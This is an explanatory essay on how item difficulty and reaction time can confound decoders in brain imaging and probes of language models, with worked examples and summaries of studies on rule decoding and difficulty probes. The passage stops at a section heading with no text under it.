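# Difficulty as a confound in language-model probes, and what brain decoding teaches about it

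## What a decoder shows, and how difficulty can stand in for the concept

Decoding is a method for finding out what information the activity in a brain or an artificial neural network carries. A researcher records the activity while the system handles many items, labels each item (as living or non-living, say, or true or false), and trains a statistical model to predict the label from the recording. Neuroscientists call this model a decoder, and researchers who study language models, the networks behind chatbots, call it a probe. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to brain-imaging work of the early 2000s and notes that several groups applied it to artificial networks around 2016.

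A decoder can predict its target, the property the researcher hopes to read, and do it well while responding to something else that goes with the target in the data. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a paper on bringing neuroscience methods to neural networks, lists this first among its reasons for caution. Difficulty is an obvious candidate. Hard items take people longer and produce more errors, and difficulty plausibly leaves traces in the activity of both brains and models. If the false statements in a dataset happen to be harder, a decoder can separate true from false by difficulty alone, and researchers could not tell this from its accuracy.

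### Decoding from brain scans

Most of the brain studies relevant here use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, a change in blood oxygen that trails neural activity by a few seconds. It measures this signal in each voxel, a box of tissue typically two or three millimetres on a side, so each reading pools the activity of a very large number of neurons. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* (Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard analysis, which looks for voxels whose time course correlates with the task and assumes that the way neighbouring voxels vary together holds no information. Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) drops that assumption and can distinguish two tasks that raise a region's average activity by the same amount but differ in which voxels rise and which fall.

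*Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, by Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, divides the procedure into four stages, using an experiment with pictures of living and non-living things as its running example. First, the experimenters select the voxels to analyse. Second, they turn each trial into a list of voxel readings labelled "living" or "non-living". Third, they train a classifier on some of the trials. Fourth, they test it on the remaining trials without showing it the labels, and count how often it is right. The classifier is usually linear, which means it multiplies each voxel's reading by a weight, adds up the products, and picks a label depending on whether the sum passes a threshold.

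Researchers usually repeat the last two stages with different trials held out, which is called cross-validation. In *Reconstruction of Arm Movement Directions from Human Motor Cortex Using fMRI*, participants made reaching movements in eight directions over six scanning runs of 40 trials each. The researchers trained a linear classifier on five runs and tested it on the sixth, repeated this until each run had been the test run once, and averaged the six accuracies. They also chose the voxels using only the training runs, so that no information from the test run could leak into the classifier.

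Holding trials out guards against overfitting, but not against much else. Overfitting is a risk because a single pattern may contain 10,000 to 50,000 voxels, according to Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, and an experiment may yield only a few hundred trials. A classifier can therefore fit its training trials perfectly even when the patterns do not differ in any real way. Now suppose a decoder learns to tell one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog, and passes a test on new scans of the same two pictures. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that it would also pass with recordings from the retina, because any two pictures produce different patterns there. To learn whether a region separates cats from dogs, the experimenter has to test on cats and dogs that were absent from training. Even that test fails if every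 cat in the collection, old and new, sits on a dark cushion, because the decoder could be detecting the cushion.

Accuracies in this literature are often modest. Weiskopf describes a study by Kamitani and Tong, who trained a decoder on visual-cortex activity while people looked at gratings tilted one way or the other. When people then viewed the two gratings overlaid and attended to one, the decoder identified the attended grating nearly 80% of the time. He also describes a study in which Soon and colleagues predicted whether people would add or subtract two numbers, four seconds before they were aware of deciding, with 59% accuracy. With two equally frequent labels, a nuisance variable could produce a similar result by agreeing with the label on only 59% of trials, though this is no evidence that one did.

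### Probing language models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector for each token position, often several thousand numbers long, called the hidden state. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides the model at the chosen point into an upstream part that produces this vector and a downstream part that turns it into an output. The probe is separate from both parts. A researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, saves the hidden states, and trains the probe on them without changing the model.

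The most common choice is a linear probe:

score = w · h + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so the score depends only on how far the hidden state lies along the direction of w. The second line is the sigmoid function, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to bring the probabilities as close to the labels as possible.

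Probe studies often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold the researcher chooses, and always guessing the more common label does not raise it above chance.

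The debate over truth and honesty in language models often involves two kinds of probe, and difficulty can confound them in different ways. A statement-truth probe predicts whether a sentence given to the model, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru", is true. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer to a question is right. For a statement-truth probe, the link between label and difficulty depends on which statements are in the dataset, and careful design can remove it, for instance by pairing each true statement with a false one about the same fact. Dataset design can't remove the link for a correctness probe, because hard questions are, almost by definition, the ones the model gets wrong more often.

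### A hundred questions

Take a model that answers 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. It gets 90% of the easy ones right and 10% of the hard ones:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 5 |
| Hard | 5 | 45 |

Suppose a probe detects only whether a question is easy or hard, and predicts "right" for easy questions and "wrong" for hard ones. It is correct on the 45 easy questions that the model got right and the 45 hard ones that the model got wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. Its AUROC is also 0.90. A reader who saw only these figures might well conclude that the model's hidden states encode whether its answer is right.

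The probe's score carries no information about any particular answer. It is the same for the five wrong answers to easy questions as for the 45 right ones, so the probe's AUROC within the easy half is 0.5, and the same holds within the hard half. Accuracy hides this, because on the hard questions alone the probe would predict "wrong" every time and be correct nine times in ten while missing all five right answers.

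Half of the 100 answers are right, so before any measurement the uncertainty about whether a random answer is right is 1 bit. Learning whether the question was easy or hard cuts it to 0.47 bits, so the easy/hard signal carries about 0.53 bits of information about correctness. Once the difficulty is known, the probe's output adds zero bits. It would have to add more than zero to support a claim about the particular answer.

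### Three meanings of difficulty

"Difficulty" covers at least three measurements, and a control for one may leave the others untouched.

Human difficulty is how hard people find an item. Researchers estimate it from the share of people who get the item right, from ratings, or from reaction times. It can differ between people, so two tasks may be equally hard on average even though each participant finds one harder than the other.

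The model's own success rate on a question is the share of its answers that are right when it attempts the question many times. The rate is specific to that model and that question, so another model will have its own rate.

The third measurement is the number of steps required, such as the digits to carry in an addition or the facts to chain together in a puzzle. It is a property of the task, or at least of one way of solving it.

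The number of steps a question takes, how hard people find it, and how often a model answers it correctly are often related, but they can differ. Recalling an obscure official's birthplace takes one step, yet almost no one can do it. A model may easily compute a long sum even though it takes many steps. A researcher who balances a dataset by school grade has therefore controlled for human difficulty, but the model's success rate may still differ between the classes.

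### Confound, mediator or component

Difficulty can stand in three different relations to the target, and the right treatment depends on which one holds.

Difficulty is a confound when it correlates with the target in the data for reasons unrelated to how the target works. For example, a dataset has this confound if its true statements are about well-known facts and its false ones are about obscure facts. Researchers can remove this difference in difficulty without losing anything they meant to study.

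Difficulty is a mediator when the target acts through it. Suppose people in a scanner sort pictures by one of two rules, and the second rule requires an extra comparison. The rule causes the extra effort, and the effort changes the brain activity. Subtracting effort from the data then removes part of the rule's real effect, so a null result may only show that the analysis removed the effect. If the analysis leaves effort in, and the rule affects a region only through effort, successful decoding shows that the rule affects the region but not that the region represents the rule.

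And it can be a component of the target. This is the awkward case for correctness probes. Write Y for the outcome of one attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and p for the model's success rate on that question. Then

Y = p + (Y − p)

The first term, p, is difficulty in the sense of the model's own success rate on the question. The second is how this attempt differs from the model's average on the same question. A probe that reads only p predicts correctness because p is part of it. That is enough to support the claim that the model is likely to get this question wrong, but not that this particular answer is wrong. If the model gives one fixed answer to each question, p is always 0 or 1 and the second term is always 0, so no analysis can separate difficulty in this sense from correctness. Separating them requires repeated, varying answers to the same question.

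The correlations can look the same in all three cases, so telling the cases apart requires an argument about what causes what. Much of the brain-imaging dispute over task rules and reaction times, which Todd, Nystrom and Cohen began in 2013, depends on that argument.

### The decoder's dictum

Why would anyone move from "a decoder can predict X from this activity" to "this activity represents X"? Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) named the principle behind the move the decoder's dictum, and then argued against it. In Gessell and colleagues' summary, the dictum holds that successful decoding is strong evidence about the information that patterns of activity represent. Spelled out, the inference needs something like these steps:

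1. A decoder predicts the label better than chance on data held out from its training.
2. So the activity carries information about the labelled property.
3. The decoder is simple enough that a downstream neuron or layer could extract the same information.
4. So the system does extract it, and the activity serves to pass it on. That is what representing the property amounts to.

The move from 1 to 2 is sound. Harding shows formally that a probe's expected loss sets an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains about the property once the hidden state is known, so a low loss guarantees that the hidden state and the property share information. But shared information is easy to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under mild assumptions, a language model's internal vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original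 sentence did. Neuroscientists call the same problem "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough decoder could recognise objects from retinal activity, although nobody thinks that the retina recognises objects.

Shared information also doesn't show which property it comes from, so difficulty can be mistaken for the concept. In a thought experiment by Gessell and colleagues, a neuroscientist successfully trains a decoder to separate living from non-living things, but dies before publishing. A colleague finds the scans and the pictures but no notes. She sees that the pictures divide into small and large things, and trains a decoder on size. It does just as well, because every living thing in the set was small and every non-living thing was large. The scans give her no reason to prefer one interpretation over the other.

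Gessell and colleagues think this may have happened in practice. Haxby and colleagues (2001) decoded categories such as bottles and shoes from a part of visual cortex where later studies found activity that varied with an object's real-world size and with whether it was animate. The obvious remedy is a new experiment with large living things and small non-living ones. Gessell and colleagues accept that this is the best practical response, but add that some further overlapping category could always remain. That is true of any empirical claim, so it is not a reason for concern by itself. A rival explanation is more serious when researchers can name it, measure it and expect to find it in the data, as they usually can with difficulty.

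*Does the brain represent words?* (2018) describes decoders that map brain scans of people listening to sentences onto the internal vectors of several neural networks, each built for a different task. The decoders performed above chance for all but one of the networks, so above-chance decoding is weak evidence about which network the brain resembles.

The best defence of the dictum rests on step 3. A linear decoder cannot do much computation of its own, so its success means that the information is already in the activity in an accessible form. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that if a linear decoder works, a single downstream neuron with enough connections to the region could read the information out. The retina example loses most of its force if the decoder is also tested on new items, because the retina's patterns for cats and dogs are too tangled for a linear decoder to carry over to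 unfamiliar animals. The dictum is also a claim about strong evidence, not proof.

This defence answers the worry about overpowered decoders, though Ivanova and colleagues note that most transformations between a language model's layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe may poorly imitate what the next layer does. The defence offers almost no protection against difficulty as a confound. Difficulty may well be linearly readable too, and it carries over to new items whenever they have the same mix of easy and hard, so a confounded decoder can satisfy both conditions.

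Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein object most strongly to step 4, arguing that a gap remains between the information a decoder uses and the information the brain represents. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* describes this gap as a question of who receives the signal. Successful decoding shows that information is available to the experimenter, but showing that the rest of the cortex receives it takes further evidence. The gap also appears in artificial networks. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, whose probes decoded a property that had been inserted at random into half of the inputs. This suggests that a property can be decodable without mattering to the task.

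One way to test whether decodable information is used is to check whether the decoder does well on the same trials as the participant. Williams and colleagues did this and concluded that task performance draws on only some of the decodable patterns. The check helps against most rival explanations, but it can't rule out difficulty, since participants do worse on hard trials by definition. Intervening directly is a stronger test. Harding proposes erasing the information about a property from the hidden state, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the model's performance drops. But she notes that one vector carries information about many properties, so erasing one may damage another. If a probe's direction mixes truth with difficulty, erasing it removes some of each, and a drop in performance shows that the model used something in that direction, but not whether it was truth or difficulty.

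Philosophers disagree about what representation requires. Harding requires that the activity carries the information, that the system uses it for the task, and that the activity could in principle misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition and objects to tying the definition to a particular task. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reviews older informational theories, on which representing something may just mean carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire. A successful probe would then settle most of the question. But by that standard the easy/hard signal in the hundred questions represents correctness, and most people who train a correctness probe mean more than that when they say a model represents correctness.

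### Predicting and representing

Much of the disagreement disappears when the claim is stated narrowly. In a passage quoted in Discover Magazine's *fMRI*, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen object only to statements of the form "Brain region A represents information X", and not to "Brain region A can predict behavior Y".

Weiskopf makes a similar distinction between two kinds of inference from brain to mind. In a functional inference, we conclude that a region is active because its function is to carry out a certain mental process. In a predictive inference, we conclude only that activity there is a reliable sign of the process, as a blood marker is a sign of diabetes. In his example, a brain signature of deception could be highly predictive, and useful in court, without tracking how the brain carries out the intent to deceive. A predictive inference can therefore still be sound when a confound has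 invalidated the functional one.

The same is true of language models. Someone who wants to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer can use a probe that detects only difficulty, which would catch 45 of the 50 errors in the hundred questions. But that probe can't show that the model represents what it has just written as false. Even its predictions of error are reliable only while difficulty and error remain correlated as they were in training.

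*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* describes another test for purely predictive uses of medical imaging, which is how much the brain signals improve on a simpler measure of the confound. Similarly, if a quick check of a question's wording predicts a language model's errors as well as the probe does, the hidden states add nothing to the prediction, and the simpler method is enough.

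## Brain imaging: the rule decoding that depended on reaction time

Neuroscientists met this problem in research on task rules. A rule specifies which button to press in response to what a person sees. For example, people who see a picture of a guitar press the cyan button under one rule and the yellow button under another. By 2013 several groups had applied MVPA to activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to decode which rule people were following, and had concluded that the region represents the rule.

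Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, collected a new fMRI dataset of this kind. A classifier could tell the rules apart in prefrontal regions, but a conventional group analysis, which compares average activity under the two rules, showed no difference. These results matched the earlier reports, and MVPA's greater sensitivity seemed to explain why only the classifier succeeded.

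Then they controlled for each participant's difference in reaction time between the two rules, and the rule decoding disappeared. These differences had averaged out across the group, so comparing only the average reaction times for the two rules would not have revealed the problem.

### How opposite differences add up

Reaction time affects an fMRI signal partly because the signal is slow. The response to a stimulus often grows with the stimulus's duration, so it should also grow with the time a person spends on a task. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* describes the resulting concern that two conditions may activate a region differently only because one takes longer to process.

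The condition that takes longer can vary from person to person. In an example from Discover Magazine, people in a scanner imagine apples or bananas. Those who ate an apple at breakfast find apples easier to imagine, and those who ate a banana find bananas easier. Activity in a region that responds to concentration will then differ between apples and bananas within each person, although that activity has nothing to do with fruit.

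In an invented example, ten subjects sort pictures by rule A and rule B. Five are 100 ms slower on A, and the other five are 100 ms slower on B. One voxel's signal rises by 1 unit for every extra 100 ms of reaction time, and its readings otherwise vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2 units. The rule affects this voxel only through reaction time.

| | Reaction time, A minus B | Signal, A minus B | Classifier accuracy |
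|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects 1–5 | +100 ms | +1 | 60% |
| Subjects 6–10 | −100 ms | −1 | 60% |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 60% |

The accuracies come from the standard formula for two bell curves of equal width. The best threshold lies halfway between the two means, and a classifier that uses it is right with probability

accuracy = Φ(|d| / 2σ)

where d is the difference between the means, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is Φ(1/4), or about 60%. Only the size of d matters. For subject 1 the classifier learns that a high reading means rule A, and for subject 6 it learns that a high reading means rule B. Both are correct for the person concerned.

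The conventional analysis averages the ten signed differences, which gives zero, so it detects no effect. The decoding analysis averages the ten accuracies and tests whether that average exceeds 50%. With 200 independent trials per person, the standard error of the average is about one percentage point, so an average of 60% easily passes the test.

If we control for reaction time separately in each subject, by subtracting from each reading the part that reaction time predicts, each subject's two bell curves coincide and accuracy falls to 50%. Todd and colleagues note that a simple linear regression can do this in many situations. But according to *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, the correction can bias accuracy downwards unless researchers redo it within each round of cross-validation.

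Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, explain why decoding accuracy in general doesn't preserve the sign of an effect. Accuracy reflects how much information the signal carries about the condition, and that amount can't be negative. In their illustration, three people with activation differences of −5, 1 and 8 all have true accuracies above 50%. Noise can push an estimated accuracy below chance, but the true accuracy can't be below chance as long as the training and test data come from the same pair of conditions. A group average above 50% therefore shows only that some people's activity carries information about the condition, not that the effect is typical or the same in everyone.

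In their simulations, they held the average activation difference at zero and increased how much individuals varied around it. As this variation grew, the test on accuracies became more likely to show an effect, and the increase was steeper with ten voxels than with one. Davis, LaRocque and colleagues (2014) had made a similar observation. If the activation differences come from difficulty, the rule decoding will look more convincing the more people differ in which rule they find harder.

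This also defeats the standard safeguard of balancing nuisance variables across participants. Experimenters often have half the participants learn rule A first and the other half rule B, for instance, so that any effect of practice cancels in the group average. The effects cancel only if they keep their signs, so that positive values in one half offset negative values in the other.

Decoding can keep the sign of the pattern difference. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, point out that a directional analysis makes sense when researchers expect the difference to be the same in everyone. One such analysis trains a single classifier on some people and tests it on others. A classifier trained on subjects 1–5 would score 40% on subjects 6–10, because the pattern difference is reversed in them. But voxels do not line up precisely between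 brains, so, as Allefeld and colleagues note, a classifier often fails on a new person for this trivial reason.

### Why the usual check misses it

The natural precaution is to test whether reaction times differ between the conditions. A group t-test on the ten subjects finds no difference. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows that such a test can miss a confound even within one person.

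In their example, a participant completes four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. The signal depends only on trial order and is 10 on the first trial of a run and 20 on the second. Reaction times follow the same pattern, at 100 and 200 ms. Both conditions therefore average a signal of 15 and a reaction time of 150 ms, and a t-test on either measure shows no difference.

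A classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets every trial wrong. If A came first in the test run, the training data contain one run in which A came first and two in which it came second. A therefore has the higher signal in most of the training data but the lower signal in the test run. The errors come entirely from a variable that the design was supposed to neutralise.

Görgen and colleagues recommend running the main analysis, unchanged, on the control data. A classifier trained on the reaction times also scores 0%, which exposes the problem. The same check would give above-chance accuracy for each of the ten invented subjects, provided that reaction time was not too noisy.

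*Roles of the Default Mode and Multiple-Demand Networks* follows this advice. The study compared the brain patterns of two groups, one working with scenes and the other with letters, and then repeated the analysis on their reaction times. Reaction times did not reliably distinguish the contexts in which people made their decisions. The differences between the groups' brain patterns also did not appear in their reaction times, so that comparison still holds. But reaction times did distinguish the sounds in both groups, with a very large effect in the letters group, so a claim that a brain region represents the sounds would need more support.

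Equal average reaction times within each person do not fully rule out the confound either. Hebart and Baker describe a case in which a linear classifier beats chance even though the mean signal is the same in both conditions, because the signal varies more in one of them. Someone whose responses are more erratic under rule B could produce such a decodable difference, and correcting for average reaction time would not remove it.

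### Whether the rule is really absent

Todd and colleagues ask whether the published findings reflect rule representations or confounds such as reaction time and difficulty. They don't conclude that prefrontal cortex fails to represent rules. That caution seems right, because reaction time may have been a mediator rather than a confound in some participants. Subject 1, for instance, might be slower on rule A because their brain holds that rule less distinctly.

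This possibility does not justify the original inference, though. If a region holds the rule, its activity should still distinguish A from B after researchers subtract whatever varies with reaction time, unless the two coincide completely. In this dataset, no detectable difference remained, so the decoding gave no evidence for a rule code beyond what differences in speed could explain. These data can't show whether a weaker or less separable code was present.

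### The reply by Woolgar, Golland and Bode

Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, built on the argument about sign and asked how far it undermined earlier findings. They compared two ways of removing the effect of reaction time from their own rule-decoding dataset. In their data the effect on rule decoding was negligible, and the details of the reaction-time model did not change the results.

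Comparing the models matters because a control for reaction time can fail if it assumes the wrong relation between reaction time and signal. Some researchers set the length of each modelled event to the reaction time, which suits activity that lasts longer on slow trials. Others add each trial's reaction time as an extra predictor, which suits activity that is stronger on slow trials. If the decoding had survived under only one model, a critic could have attributed that result to the choice of model.

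The two datasets do not contradict each other. How much of the decoding reaction time can explain depends on how much each participant's speed differs between the rules, how closely the region's activity follows speed, and how strong any real rule signal is, which can all vary between experiments. Woolgar and colleagues showed that controlling for reaction time does not always remove decoding the way it did in the 2013 data, but we can't tell from two datasets how many of the older findings would hold up under the same control.

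The more lasting disagreement is about what to do next. Woolgar and colleagues accept that MVPA is less specific because it is more sensitive, so it detects more differences, including ones of no interest. They conclude that researchers should think harder about what differs between their conditions, and that this extra work is no reason to prefer a less sensitive method.

The conventional analysis avoids the reaction-time confound only because it cannot detect differences whose direction varies from person to person. A real rule code could easily vary this way, since the voxels that respond more to rule A in one brain need not have counterparts in the same place in another. Requiring the difference to have the same sign in everyone would remove such a code along with the confound, which is a good argument for decoding.

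The drawback is that researchers have to think of the confounds and measure them. Reaction time is easy to measure because the response buttons already record it. Discover Magazine notes that the same problem could arise if some people found one set of stimuli more boring, unpleasant or amusing than the other, but few experiments record those reactions.

### The regions most exposed

The risk is highest in the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active when many kinds of task get harder. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* cites work in which frontal and parietal activity increased with reaction time across working memory, emotional processing and decision-making tasks. If a person finds rule A harder than rule B, activity in these regions will therefore tend to differ between the two rules.

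Researchers also expect to find rules in these regions, because the network supports flexible control of behaviour. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* reports that activity in the network could be used to distinguish two visual rules with 58.4% accuracy and two auditory rules with 57.4%. Participants took about half a second longer on the auditory task than on the visual one, but this can't explain either figure, because each classifier compared rules within one sense. Speed differences between the two visual rules, or between the two auditory rules, could still have contributed to the decoding in individual participants.

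*Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* gives an example, from conventional activation analysis, of a frontal effect that reaction time may largely explain. Researchers compared trials with and without conflicting information, and found equivalent activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex when they matched the two kinds of trial on reaction time. They caution that they could have missed a small effect, but matching did significantly reduce the difference. They also list sustained attention, arousal and effort among the processes that might make activity rise with reaction time, so it is unclear which processes the slower trials involved more of.

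Reaction time is decodable outside these regions too. *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered* tests whether reaction time can be predicted from activity in each of 200 brain regions. At the group level, the prediction worked in 12% of regions, compared with 3.5% for people's confidence in their answers. Behaviour was decodable much more widely once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

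For a long time, few researchers accounted for reaction time. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies, of which only 9% explicitly modelled it. Many researchers controlled for accuracy, for instance by analysing only correct trials, but a correct answer can still be slow and effortful.

### Later studies that kept their result

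Several later studies still found positive results after controlling for reaction time. Wisniewski, Forstmann and Brass (2019, *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes*) scanned 42 people and excluded seven for moving their heads too much. On each trial, participants chose one of two mappings from objects to coloured buttons, waited between two and six seconds, then saw an object and responded. The researchers decoded the chosen mapping from the waiting period with 54.61% accuracy in parietal cortex and 54.66% in a region of the right frontal lobe. Accuracy was 49.64% in auditory cortex, which should hold no information about the choice.

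Average reaction times did not differ between the mappings. Individual participants could still have been faster with one mapping than another, so Wisniewski and colleagues also regressed reaction time out of each person's data. After this control, decoding accuracy was 54.61% in parietal cortex and 54.66% in frontal cortex.

These figures and their standard errors match the uncorrected ones to two decimal places. Correcting noisy data usually changes the decoding accuracy at least slightly, so the match makes it hard to judge how much the control could have detected. The timing of the experiment may be the better defence, because the decoded activity came before the object appeared, and a slow response cannot prolong activity that precedes it. People might still have prepared harder for the mapping they found more difficult.

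A small confound could produce an accuracy near 54%. In the invented voxel above, a reaction-time difference of about 46 ms between the rules would be enough. But Hebart and Baker warn against reading a low accuracy as a weak effect, because accuracy depends heavily on choices such as how many scans researchers average before decoding. The low accuracy makes a control necessary, but it isn't evidence against the finding.

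*Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* controls for reaction time by adding the reaction-time difference between conditions to its model of the difference between their brain patterns. Reaction time explained no additional variance in either the multiple demand network or the default mode network. The main findings also held. Patterns in both networks still distinguished the steps of a task, more strongly in the multiple demand network. Only patterns in the default mode network distinguished one task from another.

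Another approach is to decode slowness directly. In *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, participants responded more slowly in the self-reference condition than in the other-reference condition, and a classifier separated the two from medial prefrontal activity with 63.14% accuracy. A second classifier, trained to separate the slow blocks from the fast ones in the same data, reached 51.71%, which was not significantly above chance. If slowness had driven the original result, the second classifier should have done much better. But the test may not have been sensitive enough, because it found no region anywhere in the brain that separated slow blocks from fast ones, while other work has decoded reaction time from many regions.

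A control for reaction time can also fail to remove the effect of difficulty, because reaction time is only a proxy for it. A person can respond just as quickly under a harder rule by concentrating more. Reaction times would then not differ between the rules, so regressing them out would leave the difference in effort in the signal, and decoding could still depend on it.

### The same loss of sign in refitted probes

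The argument about signs applies to language-model probes as well as to brain imaging. Decoding loses the sign of an effect because researchers fit a new decoder for each participant. Probe researchers similarly fit new weights for every model and layer, since their hidden states have no common coordinates, and often for every dataset too. Each fit can point the weights in whichever direction separates the labels, so a probe that detects only difficulty will beat chance whether the true statements are the easy ones or the hard ones.

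Suppose that a probe reads only difficulty, and that we fit it to two datasets of true and false statements. In the first, the false statements are about obscure facts, and in the second, the true statements are. The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.7 on the first dataset and, after refitting, 0.7 on the second, with its weights reversed. These matching results are not evidence for a general truth signal, even though difficulty runs in opposite directions in the two datasets, because the effect of difficulty would cancel out only if the probe stayed the same. Without refitting, the probe would score 0.3 on the second dataset, so testing an unchanged probe under new conditions can reveal a reliance on difficulty that refitting hides.

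Comparisons across models are most similar to the brain-imaging case. Even on a dataset balanced for human difficulty, one model may do worse on the true statements and another on the false ones. Across a dozen models, these gaps could average zero even if every probe relied on the gap in its own model. Reporting that success rates match on average would repeat the mistake of checking reaction times only at the group level.

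Averaging probe results over layers does not cancel the difficulty confound, because every layer of a model processes the same statements, with the same link between label and difficulty. Refitting the probe at each layer lets it use difficulty in whatever direction that layer represents it. Success at twenty layers may therefore reflect the same confound each time.

Many probe studies use one model and one dataset, so there is no group average to mask a confound. Difficulty can still be confounded with the label, but only in one direction, which researchers can measure. The advice of Görgen and colleagues applies directly here. Researchers can train the same kind of classifier on only a difficulty score for each item, separately for every model and dataset, and see how well it predicts the label. This is easier with a language model than with a person, because researchers can ask the model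 the same question hundreds of times and estimate its success rate without the model getting tired or remembering its earlier answers.

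## Direct decoding: difficulty is readable in language models

Difficulty can confound a probe only if the hidden states encode it. The direct test is to train a probe to predict difficulty, which Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) did for 60 open models in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*.

The questions came from Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection that gives each question a difficulty score. The scores are based on human performance for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the programming site Codeforces, and on other language models' performance for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The AMC and GSM8K scores use item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and solver ability together, so that a question does not look easy merely because strong solvers attempted it.

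Lugoloobi and Russell sampled 500 questions from each set and put each in the model's usual chat format. They recorded the hidden states at every layer for the few tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer. For each layer and token position, they cross-validated a linear probe, training it on 400 questions and testing it on the other 100 each time. They scored the probes by Spearman rank correlation, which compares two orderings and is 1 if they match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

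The best probes reached correlations of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. Even the weakest model, with half a billion parameters, reached 0.82 on AMC. These scores are slightly optimistic because each model's best layer and position were chosen by the same cross-validation, but that can't explain correlations this large. Half of the best probes for Codeforces used the final token before the answer, while the best positions for the two mathematics sets were spread over the last 16 tokens.

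To see whether larger models carry more information about difficulty, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between each correlation ρ and a perfect score:

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.066 for Codeforces, 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K. A model ten times larger would therefore have a gap about 14%, 10% and 5% smaller, respectively. On AMC, that would raise a correlation of 0.85 to about 0.865. Model size explained 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap on AMC and 12% on GSM8K.

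### Human difficulty and the model's own success

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude from the gap between 0.88 and 0.58 that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. But the two sets differ in their questions as well as their labels, and grade-school problems may be harder to rank. Neither label measures the model's own success rate, which is the difficulty most likely to confound a correctness probe.

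In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) removed the first problem by using both kinds of label on the same AMC questions. They estimated each model's success rate from 50 sampled answers per question for two Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with three settings for how long it reasons. The table gives the rank correlations for linear probes on hidden states recorded before the answer.

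| Target | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Own success rate | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Some of the shortfall in the second row is probably measurement error. If a model gets a question right half the time, an estimate from five attempts has a standard error of 22 percentage points. At the high setting, GPT-OSS-20B also solved 84% of the problems by majority vote, which leaves little variation to rank. But with 50 attempts the standard error falls to 7 points, and the Qwen probes still reached only 0.64. It seems easier to decode what people find hard from a model's hidden states than to decode what the model itself will get wrong.

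The own-success probe's predictions overlap only partly with human difficulty scores. The correlation between them fell from about 0.65 at the low setting to about 0.45 at the high one, and at every setting the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did. Matching items by human scores would therefore not be enough to control for how difficult they are for the model.

The readable signals also change as a model trains. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces the better ones. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They refitted the probes at every checkpoint. The AMC probes held steady or improved, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half their performance in the early and middle layers.

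With the overall trend across training steps removed, checkpoints with better AMC probes had higher accuracy (p < 0.001), while checkpoints with better GSM8K probes had lower accuracy (p = 0.022). These p-values are weak evidence because they come from one training run of 67 steps, and neighbouring checkpoints are almost the same model. The GSM8K difficulty scores also stayed fixed while the model improved, so they may have become a worse measure of how hard the problems were for it. Still, a difficulty control that works at one checkpoint may need refitting at the next.

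### Does the model use the difficulty signal?

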